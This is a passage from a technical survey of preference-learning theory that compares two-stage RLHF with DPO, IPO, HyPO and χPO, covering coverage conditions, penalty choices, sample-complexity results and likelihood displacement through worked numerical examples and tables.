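If we train two-stage RLHF on the same comparisons and set r̂(A) = 0, then r̂(B) = ln 2. If we also require every reward to lie between −ln 4 and ln 4, the reward model can assign C any value in that range. The RLHF policy is proportional to (0.5, 0.8, 0.1 × exp(r̂(C))), so π(C) lies between 0.025/1.325 ≈ 0.019 and 0.4/1.7 ≈ 0.235.

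| Policy | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, π* | 0.377 | 0.604 | 0.019 | 0.281 |
| Reference policy, π_ref | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.139 |
| RLHF with r̂(C) = ln 4, its worst case | 0.294 | 0.471 | 0.235 | −0.122 |
| A DPO solution with a high probability of C | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.870 | −2.789 |

The bound prevents the worst outcomes, but RLHF can still leave the model worse than it was before training. This result also depends on fixing r̂(A) at zero. If the reward model can shift all its outputs, r̂(A) = −ln 4 and r̂(C) = ln 4 also satisfy the bound. C's probability then rises to 0.55 and J falls to −1.23.

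Theorem 4.2 does not cover this case, because Song and colleagues assume that the dataset's responses come from π_ref. Here π_ref produces C a tenth of the time and the data never contain it, so local coverage fails. Xiong and colleagues consider data from an arbitrary source and say that both PPO and DPO need data covering the whole response space to reach π*. The example is consistent with this, since neither method can find π* without learning about C. Song and colleagues can give RLHF a better guarantee because in their setting a policy that stays close to π_ref also stays close to the data.

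Without the bound, r̂(C) can be any real number, and RLHF again has the same set of solutions as DPO, as in the theorems of Swamy and colleagues. This does not conflict with the result of Song and colleagues, because the theorems assume matching reward and policy classes, while Song and colleagues compare a bounded reward model with a policy whose implicit reward has no bound. Bounding the implicit reward in the same way would also make the two sets equal, and DPO would then have the values the table gives for RLHF.

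Song and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They argue that the belief that the methods are equivalent assumes DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward at every response, which no supervised method can achieve. That criticism applies to the claim that both methods reach π*, but not to the theorems of Swamy and colleagues, which show only that the methods have the same optima, which may be poor.

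Simple training would also not produce the worst cases in the table. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and gradient descent starts from π_ref. A comparison between A and B raises one of their scores, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves C's score unchanged. Training ends at about (0.347, 0.555, 0.098), with J ≈ 0.196. Two-stage RLHF reaches the same policy if its reward model has one score per response, starting at zero. In a real network the responses share parameters, so training on A and B can also change C's score, and this calculation does not predict the direction.

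Fresh labels on C would remove the ambiguity for both methods, which even unlimited labels on A and B could not do. Suppose a labeler compares C with A ten times and A wins seven. The estimated reward of C minus that of A is then ln(3/7) ≈ −0.847, while the true difference is −1.386. Even with this error, both methods move to about (0.372, 0.596, 0.032), with a value of 0.278. Imputed labels would not help, because they would repeat the reward model's errors about C.

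Sampling from the current policy helps direct new labels to such mistakes. The DPO policy that writes C 87 percent of the time would produce a pair containing C and one other response in 23 percent of draws, so a labeler would soon catch the error. Sampling from π_ref would also reveal this error, since 18 percent of draws would produce such a pair, but it would rarely reveal an error on a response that π_ref almost never writes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes how coverage changes as online DPO trains on its own samples, and proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons that any offline method needs when they all come from the starting policy.

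### An earlier result that uses deterministic preferences

Before Song and colleagues' work, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved that every policy two-stage RLHF can return minimizes the DPO loss, and that some policies it cannot return do too.

The first half of the proof resembles the equivalence arguments. The implicit reward of an exactly optimized RLHF policy equals the learned reward up to a constant, so that policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

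Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the data contain one comparison, in which y1 beats y2. If a policy gives y1 and y2 probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is smallest when b = 0. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can never return this policy, because π_ref gives y3 zero probability, and multiplying zero by the exponential of any finite reward gives zero.

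Song and colleagues criticize this example because it assumes y1 always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this would require y1 to have an infinitely higher reward, which contradicts the assumption that r* is bounded. Their own construction allows noisy preferences and requires the learned reward to be accurate on y1 and y2.

Both constructions still rely on π_ref giving y3 zero probability. If π_ref instead gave y3 a probability of one in a million, a reward model that had never seen y3 could assign it a reward high enough for RLHF to put 90 percent of its probability on y3. With no bound on the reward, RLHF could then return any policy that DPO can, so RLHF's policies would no longer be a proper subset of DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that each reward corresponds to exactly one policy also requires π_ref to be positive everywhere, so the difference found by Xu and colleagues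 arises exactly where that correspondence fails.

Xu and colleagues say that RLHF's reward model can also overrate unfamiliar responses, but that the KL penalty on newly sampled responses limits the damage. In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of such responses low.

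### Models that give every response some probability

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Every possible response therefore has a positive probability under π_ref. Since the set of responses is also finite, no policy has an infinite reverse KL, so the J = −∞ case cannot occur, and global coverage always holds for some finite C_glo.

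That constant can be enormous. Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. There are more than 10^510 sequences of 100 tokens, so π_ref must give at least one of them a probability below 10^−510. If the policy class includes a policy that nearly always writes that sequence, C_glo is around 10^510 or larger. Theorem 4.1 then gives no useful guarantee for any error that a developer could hope to achieve.

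The same failure can occur even when no response has zero probability. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, β = 1, and π_ref writes a certain response once in 160,000 times. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward is correct except on this response, where it is too high by 20. The mean squared error is 20²/160,000 = 0.0025, so the fit looks excellent. But exp(20) is about 485 million, so the policy writes this response more than 99.9 percent of the time. J is then about −12 instead of 0, because the policy incurs a large penalty for choosing a response that π_ref rarely writes. Ten thousand pairs from π_ref would have only about a 12 percent chance of including the response even once. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to show that DPO's forward KL can also be arbitrarily large. A reward model with outputs between −1 and 1 could raise the response's probability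 by a factor of at most exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

The local coverage constant, C_loc, can also be very large. Song and colleagues note that a policy can have a small reverse KL and still produce some responses exponentially more often than π_ref does. Suppose π_ref gives a response a probability of 10^−510. A policy that produces it once in 1,200 times, and otherwise behaves like π_ref, has a reverse KL below 1, but its ratio for that response is about 10^507. If the class contains every policy, considering only those with a reverse KL of at most 1 therefore reduces the constant by a factor of only about 1,200. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C_loc is reasonably small.

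For exactly optimized RLHF, the bound on the reward gives a better constant than the bound on the KL. No response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref, and the same argument applies to π* if r* has the same bound. With R′ = 1, this factor is about 7 for β = 1, about 5 × 10^8 for β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10^17 for β = 0.05. The separation between RLHF and DPO therefore still holds for softmax models, but at the small values of β that developers often use, RLHF's guarantee is also too weak to predict how well a model will perform.

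Song and colleagues' measurements support the same point. They trained DPO on a summarization task with β = 0.05 and found a reverse KL of 44.9 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 for one with 2.8 billion. The reward model gave the larger model's summaries an average score of 2.43, so R′ is at least 2.43 and the limit in Lemma 4.1 is at least 97. DPO stayed below that limit, although it was not guaranteed to.

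A guarantee that depended only on C*, the single-policy constant, would be far more useful, because π* is usually much closer to π_ref than the worst policy is. Song and colleagues conjecture that standard RLHF cannot have such a guarantee, because the KL penalty does too little to discourage responses whose rewards are uncertain. Pessimism addresses this by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version of RLHF competes with any policy that the data cover well, but they measure coverage with features of the responses instead of probability ratios. According to *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the shortfall in J shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons in their result, and later work improved the rate to 1/n, both up to logarithmic factors.

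In the A and B example, a pessimistic method would give C the lowest allowed reward, −ln 4, and return π*. It succeeds because C is the worst response. If C were the best, the method would still give it the lowest reward, and only new labels could reveal the mistake.

### Whether exploration explains the separation

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) restate Song and colleagues' result in their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, and attribute it to exploration. In their proof sketch, offline methods cannot learn about good responses missing from the dataset, but online methods can discover them by generating their own data.

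This explanation does not match Theorem 4.2. The reward model is fixed before policy optimization begins, and no one labels the new samples. The theorem defines the RLHF policy as the exact maximizer of the objective, regardless of how a developer finds it. In Proposition 4.1, DPO fails because it puts probability on a response that π_ref never generates, not because it misses a good one.

In the A and B example, if r̂(C) is too high, an online method that samples C will receive a high score and generate C more often. The method has no way to detect that the reward model's score is wrong. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF in these terms and adds that the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data.

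Raheja and Pochhi also change the condition in Song and colleagues' theorem. They define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and state that this is enough for online methods such as PPO. Song and colleagues prove their result for local coverage, which requires the data to cover every policy in a region around π_ref, and conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone is not enough.

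Exploration can matter for methods that collect online preference labels, such as the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, but Song and colleagues leave these methods to future work. In their theorem, new samples only let a developer estimate and control the reverse KL.

An experiment by He and colleagues fits this narrower account. They trained models with DPO and RLHF on a dialogue dataset and tracked them as they moved away from π_ref. DPO kept getting better at predicting held-out comparisons, but its win rate against π_ref peaked and then declined. RLHF's win rate rose throughout the range they tested, even though its reward model received no new labels. DPO did better than RLHF at the same reverse KL while both were close to π_ref, where the original comparisons were most informative.

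## Whether a different penalty removes the offline disadvantage

The theorems of Song and colleagues do not establish whether DPO needs global coverage because it is offline or because of how it penalizes distance from π_ref. Later methods help separate the two causes by changing the penalty while keeping the fixed comparisons.

### Where DPO's penalty acts

Two-stage RLHF penalizes distance from π_ref on the responses the policy generates, while DPO uses log-ratios only on responses in the comparison data. In DPO, β therefore only sets how large a difference in log-ratios corresponds to a given difference in reward. If the comparisons imply that response B's reward exceeds response A's by ln 2, the DPO loss is smallest when their log-ratios differ by (ln 2)/β, so doubling β halves that difference. A response that appears in no comparison doesn't enter the loss, whatever the value of β.

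Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, no loss of DPO's general form can improve the policy on prompts where π_ref is poor and also leave it unchanged where π_ref is ideal. This includes versions of DPO with penalties other than KL. In DPO, the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss is zero when the policy equals π_ref. For almost any set of recorded preferences, moving this difference away from zero lowers the loss, so training changes the policy even on prompts where π_ref was already ideal. The problem is not limited to offline training, because the optimum of J multiplies π_ref by exp(r*/β), so exactly optimized RLHF also moves away from π_ref on every prompt whose responses differ in reward.

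### IPO and near-certain preferences

The penalty can also fail on responses in the data. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, argued that the penalty loses its effect when labelers nearly always agree. If labelers prefer B to A with probability p, the DPO loss on that pair is smallest when the log-ratios differ by ln(p/(1 − p))/β. This difference grows without limit as p approaches one, so for any positive β, A's probability under the optimal policy approaches zero.

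IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average probability of beating a response from π_ref, which always lies between zero and one. Hu and colleagues give its loss as

L_IPO = E[ ( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )² ].

On a single pair, the IPO loss is smallest when the log-ratios differ by (2p − 1)/(2β), which is finite even at p = 1. With p = 0.999 and β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of B over A by about 150, while DPO multiplies them by about 10^30.

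The squared loss also has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the reward difference u grows. The second derivative of the logistic loss is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and less than 0.007 at u = 5. A large error in a large reward difference therefore barely changes the DPO loss. This is why guarantees for methods that fit the Bradley-Terry model usually contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

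In exchange, IPO optimizes a different objective from J. In the three-response example with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons, it returns a policy of about (0.478, 0.449, 0.073), which still ranks A above B. This policy has a J of 0.202, compared with 0.281 for π*. Lowering IPO's β would put B first, but no value of β reproduces π*, because win rates are not proportional to rewards.

IPO also does not constrain the probabilities of responses missing from the preference data. If labelers compare only A and B, its loss fixes π(B)/π(A) at about 0.945 but does not determine C's probability. Song and colleagues' proof that IPO can fail also relies on responses missing from the data.

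### Adding a reverse KL on new samples

Song and colleagues repair DPO by enforcing the limit on reverse KL under which it has the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF. In the idealized version, filtered DPO, a developer removes every policy above that limit before training. Nobody can check every policy a network can represent, so their practical method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), turns the limit into a penalty and minimizes

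L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For the second term, HyPO samples two new responses to each prompt from the current policy at every training step and estimates the KL gradient from their log-ratios. It needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

The guarantee applies to the filtered version and does not automatically extend to HyPO. Replacing a limit with a penalty is safe for convex problems, but the DPO loss is not convex in the policy, and developers tune λ by hand instead of deriving it from R′. The penalty also biases the policy away from π* and toward π_ref, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, when π* minimizes the DPO loss and passes the filter. This bias was weak in Song and colleagues' summarization runs, which used λ = 0.0001.

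Suppose again that labelers compare only A and B. With a very small λ, HyPO picks the policy with the lowest reverse KL among those that fit the data. That policy is about (0.344, 0.551, 0.105), and its J is 0.183, better than the reference policy's 0.139 and the bad DPO solution's −2.79. But unlabeled samples contain no information about C's reward, so C stays near its reference probability of 0.1 when it should fall to 0.019.

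Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia models of two sizes. They had GPT-4 judge 600 summaries and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

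KL fell by a large amount at both sizes. The evidence for a better win rate is stronger for the larger model, because at 1.4 billion parameters the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 points for each method. Sampling also slowed training, which took four to five hours compared with one to two for DPO.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for DPO and 26.0 percent for the original model. Unlike DPO, HyPO also penalized response length in this test, so the reverse KL penalty may not account for the whole difference.

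Adding a KL term does not close the whole gap to online training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's summarization win rate is still below the one an earlier paper, whose setup they mostly followed, reported for PPO. PPO scores its new samples with a reward model, while HyPO uses its new samples only to measure distance from π_ref. If the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as HyPO, any remaining advantage for PPO would have to come from how the methods generalize or how well they optimize.

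### Why a chi-squared penalty controls probability ratios

A small reverse KL still allows very large probability ratios, because it averages their logarithms.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the average ratio itself:

C_avg(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

Apart from constants, this average is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. If π_ref writes a response once in a million times and the trained policy writes it once in a hundred, the response adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the average, but only 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.09 to the reverse KL.

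This average also measures how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let d(y) be the error of the learned reward on response y. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π |d| = E_{π_ref}[ (π/π_ref) |d| ] ≤ √( C_avg(π) · E_{π_ref}[d²] ).

If the mean squared error on responses from π_ref is ε², a policy can appear better than it is by at most about ε√C_avg, and its penalty is βC_avg. The difference, ε√C_avg − βC_avg, never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves from π_ref. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a bound, because C_avg can become enormous while the KL stays small.

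Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss:

L_χPO = −E log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − βφ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

In DPO, φ(z) is log z, and the chi-squared penalty adds the extra z. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip limits the predicted reward difference to between −2R and 2R.

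Under this combined penalty, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. In the earlier example, a reward error of 20 made DPO's policy almost always produce a response that π_ref produces once in 160,000 samples. With the same error and β = 1, the χPO policy produces it about once in 8,800 samples.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the χPO policy's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen policy π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C_avg(π′)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The reward has no KL term, and the result assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the responses come from π_ref. This is a single-policy guarantee because the bound uses C_avg only for π′. In the three-response example, C_avg is 1.2 for π*, 2.5 for a policy that always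 answers B and 10 for one that always answers C. The value of 10 doesn't affect the bound when π′ is either of the first two policies.

The theorem also assumes that, for every policy in the class, implicit rewards for the same prompt differ by at most a fixed amount. This assumption resembles Song and colleagues' bound on RLHF's reward model and matters just as much. When labelers compare only A and B, χPO's loss, like DPO's, does not directly constrain C, and the clip affects only recorded pairs. If implicit rewards can differ by at most ln 64 ≈ 4.16, twice the true range in that example, DPO can still give C a probability of 0.83, while χPO can give it at most about 0.32.

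Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems to bring back global coverage, because it limits the ratio for every policy in the class. They reply that the assumption is harmless under their penalty, since the optimal policy already satisfies the limit. Under KL, the optimal policy may have a ratio near exp(R/β), so a class limited to much smaller ratios could exclude it.

### An error that two-stage RLHF shares

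Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy produces a0 with probability 1/2, a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and a3 otherwise. The true rewards are 1/2 for a0, 1 for a1, and 0 for a2 and a3. The model can represent only this reward function and one that swaps the rewards of a1 and a2.

With n = 100, about one dataset in seven contains neither a1 nor a2. Both reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, so training may select the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 produces the worthless a2 about 60 percent of the time and earns 0.30 less reward than a policy that always answers a0. Retuning DPO's β reduces this loss only to about 0.08. χPO with β = 0.1 produces a2 about 3 percent of the time and earns 0.03 less than that policy.

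In this example, DPO fits one of the two allowed reward functions to the data and returns the policy that is optimal for it under a KL penalty. Two-stage RLHF with the same two reward functions does the same, so generating text during training would not prevent the error. Huang and colleagues also prove guarantees for a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, so changing the penalty works for both methods.

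They compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR using a Pythia model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when β is small or training runs too long, and χPO mostly doesn't, but their best results differ by less than one point, which is within the noise. A developer who already tunes β and stops training early would gain little from switching to χPO on this task. Comparing the methods at equal β favors χPO somewhat, because its penalty is stronger at the same setting.

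### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Pessimism may also remove the offline disadvantage. Zhan and colleagues proved in 2023 that an explicitly pessimistic method can learn from offline comparisons under single-policy coverage, but Song and colleagues consider that method computationally intractable.

In 2024, three groups led by Liu, Cen and Fisch proposed a simpler form, which Huang and colleagues call DPO+SFT. It minimizes

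L_DPO(π) − αβ E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π(y) ],

where α > 0 sets the weight of the second term, an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_ref. The connection to pessimism follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Let π_r be the optimal policy for a reward r, and let J_r be the objective with r in place of r*. Then

J_r(π_r) − J_r(π_ref) = β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The left side is the improvement over π_ref that r predicts. Raising the probability of π_ref's own responses lowers the right side, so the extra term favors rewards that fit the comparisons but predict little improvement. When labelers compare only A and B, a small α leaves C at its reference probability of 0.1, and the policy's J is 0.192. Unlike HyPO, this method needs samples only from π_ref.

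Its single-policy guarantees require a convex policy class, meaning that a suitable mixture of two policies in the class also belongs to it. Huang and colleagues point out that language models don't satisfy this condition and prove that the method can fail without convexity. In their four-response example, the class contains only two policies, one that favors a1 and one that favors a2. Because π_ref treats a1 and a2 identically, the supervised term has the same value for both policies and can't break the tie. A cautious policy that favored a0 would be better, but the class doesn't contain one.

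### Faster rates for the regularized objective

χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to bring the shortfall in raw reward below ε. (From here on, ε is the shortfall, not the reward error.) Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that offline learning can need only about 1/ε samples when the target is the regularized objective J.

J is flat near its optimum, so a small reward error causes a much smaller loss in J. In the three-response example with β = 1, overestimating B's reward by 0.2 reduces J by 0.0046, and halving the error to 0.1 cuts that loss to 0.0012, about a quarter as much. The squared error of an estimated reward typically shrinks like 1/n, so the loss in J does too.

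*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate under single-policy coverage. In its main setting, the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response rather than a comparison, but the paper extends the results to Bradley-Terry labels. The algorithm returns the policy that is optimal for a pessimistic estimate of the reward. Without pessimism, the bound involves the reward error under a policy between π* and the learned one, and only global coverage controls that error. When the estimate never exceeds the true reward, the responses with the largest errors lose probability, so the error under π* is enough to bound the loss.

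Zhao and colleagues find that a chi-squared penalty removes the coverage term, even without pessimism. They subtract the penalty from every policy's score, so a policy far from π_ref is no longer a good target. Huang and colleagues use nearly the same penalty but judge policies by raw reward. They still need coverage of π′, because the penalty on π′, βC_avg(π′), reappears as part of the shortfall.

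In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use preference labels and keep the ordinary KL penalty. They fit a reward by maximum likelihood and take the policy that maximizes it under that penalty, without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy produced this way can make a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as π_ref does, so data that cover π_ref also cover every candidate. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/ε, but it also includes the factor 6 exp(2/β + 1)/β, which is about 120 at β = 1 and 8 × 10^10 at β = 0.1.

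*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact result. It covers S prompts with A possible responses each, noisy numerical rewards and no generalization between responses. To reach a shortfall of ε, a pessimistic algorithm needs about SAC*/(βε) samples when ε is below roughly β, and about SAC*/ε² otherwise. Up to logarithmic factors, no offline algorithm can do better in the worst case. At β = 0.05, the faster rate helps only a developer who wants a shortfall below about 0.05. Because A counts every possible response, the bound is useless for whole responses from a language model unless the model generalizes between them.

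| Result | Feedback | Target | Coverage | Samples needed, up to other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | Preferences | Raw reward | Chosen policy π′ | C_avg(π′)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL | Rewards, extended to preferences | J | Optimal policy | 1/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, chi-squared | Rewards, extended to preferences | Reward minus chi-squared penalty | None | 1/(βε) |
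| Wu and colleagues | Preferences | J | Reference policy | exp(2/β)/(βε) |
| Ji and colleagues | Rewards | J | Optimal policy | SAC*/(βε) or SAC*/ε² |

Two related papers change other parts of the problem. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* uses Bradley-Terry labels and single-policy coverage while protecting the labelers' privacy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) replaces the target's reverse KL with the forward KL.

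### What no penalty can repair

These results show that offline learning does not inherently need global coverage. DPO and IPO need it when nothing limits the probability they can give to responses outside the data. χPO's guarantee assumes a bound on the implicit reward that Song and colleagues' counterexamples violate, so it is compatible with their conjecture about other offline methods.

With such a bound, DPO has the same protection as two-stage RLHF, but both can still magnify reward errors by a factor of up to exp(R/β) because of the KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty or a workable form of pessimism reduces this weakness without new labels.

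Whatever penalty an offline algorithm uses, it still needs data that cover a good policy. The lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues apply to every offline algorithm and grow in proportion to C*. When preferences contain cycles, covering one good policy may not be enough. Huang and colleagues construct two preference models that no offline algorithm can reliably tell apart, however many comparisons it has, even though each model has a best policy whose probability ratios never exceed 2. In at least one of the two cases, the algorithm's shortfall, measured by how badly its policy can lose to another policy, stays at or above 1/8.

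The four-response example has the same limit on a smaller scale. χPO avoids most of the damage from choosing the wrong reward function, but its performance is measured against a0, not the better response a1. If the dataset contains neither a1 nor a2, no penalty can reveal which of them is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a1 beats a2 about 73 percent of the time, so a majority vote over 31 new labels on that pair would correctly pick a1 more than 99 percent of the time.

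## What happens to responses the data do not contain

The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses that appear in no comparison. Those probabilities depend on the parameterization (how the network turns its parameters into probabilities), where training starts, and how it proceeds.

### A separate score for each response

A tabular policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training on comparisons between A and B leaves C's score unchanged, as in the earlier example, but C's probability can still change because the probabilities must sum to one.

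Suppose π_ref gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, β = 1, and labelers prefer B to A nine times in ten. Gradient descent from π_ref triples B's weight, divides A's by three and leaves C's unchanged. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.15 although no label concerns it, and it would rise by the same amount if C were the worst possible response.

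Song and colleagues simulated a larger case with 500 responses and random rewards between −10 and 10. They trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among half of the responses and found that the average probability of the other half rose. This cannot happen if all 500 scores start equal and training uses plain gradient descent. Each comparison raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, so the average score of the compared responses stays fixed. Spreading scores around a fixed average increases the sum of their exponentials, which leaves less probability for the other responses. The reported rise must come from something else in the setup, such as the starting policy or the optimizer.

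Training a tabular policy on a single comparison always makes the preferred response more likely. If the same training makes the preferred response less likely in a language model, the cause must be the model's shared parameters.

### Shared features

A linear softmax policy represents each response y by a list of numbers, its features φ(y), and sets π(y) proportional to exp(w·φ(y)). Training adjusts only the weights w, so learning from a comparison between two responses changes the probability of every response with related features.

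Song and colleagues give an example in which the features are (1, 0) for y1, (½, ½) for y2 and (0, 1) for y3. The reference policy is uniform, and the data contain only y1 and y2. Because the features of y2 are halfway between those of y1 and y3, any reward that is linear in the features changes by the same amount from y1 to y2 as from y2 to y3. Comparisons between y1 and y2 are therefore enough to determine the reward of y3.

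Suppose y2 beats y1 two times in three and β = 1. The fitted reward rises by ln 2 from each response to the next, so the trained policy is proportional to (1, 2, 4), or about (0.143, 0.286, 0.571). The probability of y2, the preferred response, has fallen from 0.333 to 0.286. If the true reward is linear in these features, this policy is optimal, and y2 should lose probability because the third response, which the data never contained, is better.

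Song and colleagues' printed example contains an error. The true reward's weights of (10, 1) make y1 the best response and y3 the worst, so a correct policy would make y1 more likely, not y3. Swapping the weights gives y1, y2 and y3 rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, which restores their conclusion. With β = 1, y3 then receives about 98.9 percent of the probability, and both recorded responses become less likely.

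This success does not contradict their theorem that DPO needs global coverage, because here they measure coverage with features instead of probability ratios. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data. Their condition limits the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ under every policy. If the data contain y1 and y2 equally often, this quantity is 2 for each of them and 10 for y3. The data never contain y3, so its probability ratio is infinite, but the data still cover its features.

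They also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and did not include the best one. Under both DPO and two-stage RLHF, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while the log-probability of the best response rose. A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses can therefore happen under either method, and it does not necessarily mean that training has failed.

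### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Several groups had already noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The loss allows this, because it falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios widens in favor of the preferred response.

If the responses in the dataset are sampled from π_ref, their log-probabilities must fall on average during training, because the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. The rejected responses could account for the whole decrease. An earlier explanation assumed that the preferred responses alone have the same distribution as samples from π_ref, which would mean that their log-probabilities must also fall on average. Song and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, since developers usually draw both responses from the same model.

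In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier work had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, long responses, interactions between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. To test whether these factors were necessary, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with single-token answers.

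| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |

These are the largest decreases during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The decrease in the last row is benign, because the probability moved to variants such as a lowercase "yes". In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. Models without the initial fine-tuning gave similar results, as did IPO.

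In their explanation, a language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden representation, and gives each possible next token z the score W_z·h, where W_z is a vector belonging to that token. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected, so the score of any other token z changes in proportion to the inner product of W_z with this difference. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction may point toward "Yes". The preferred token loses probability when its score rises by less than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

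The earlier example with three responses on a line shows how both groups can be right. Let y1 be "Never", y2 be "No" and y3 be "Yes". Labelers again prefer "No" to "Never" two times in three, and training again produces the policy (0.143, 0.286, 0.571). The last two columns differ only in the true reward of "Yes", the response the data do not contain.

| | π_ref | Trained policy | Reward linear in the features | "Yes" is a bad answer |
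|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, "Never" | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| y2, "No" | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| y3, "Yes" | 0.333 | 0.571 | 1.386 | −1.386 |
| J before training | | | 0.693 | −0.231 |
| J after training | | | 0.847 | −0.737 |

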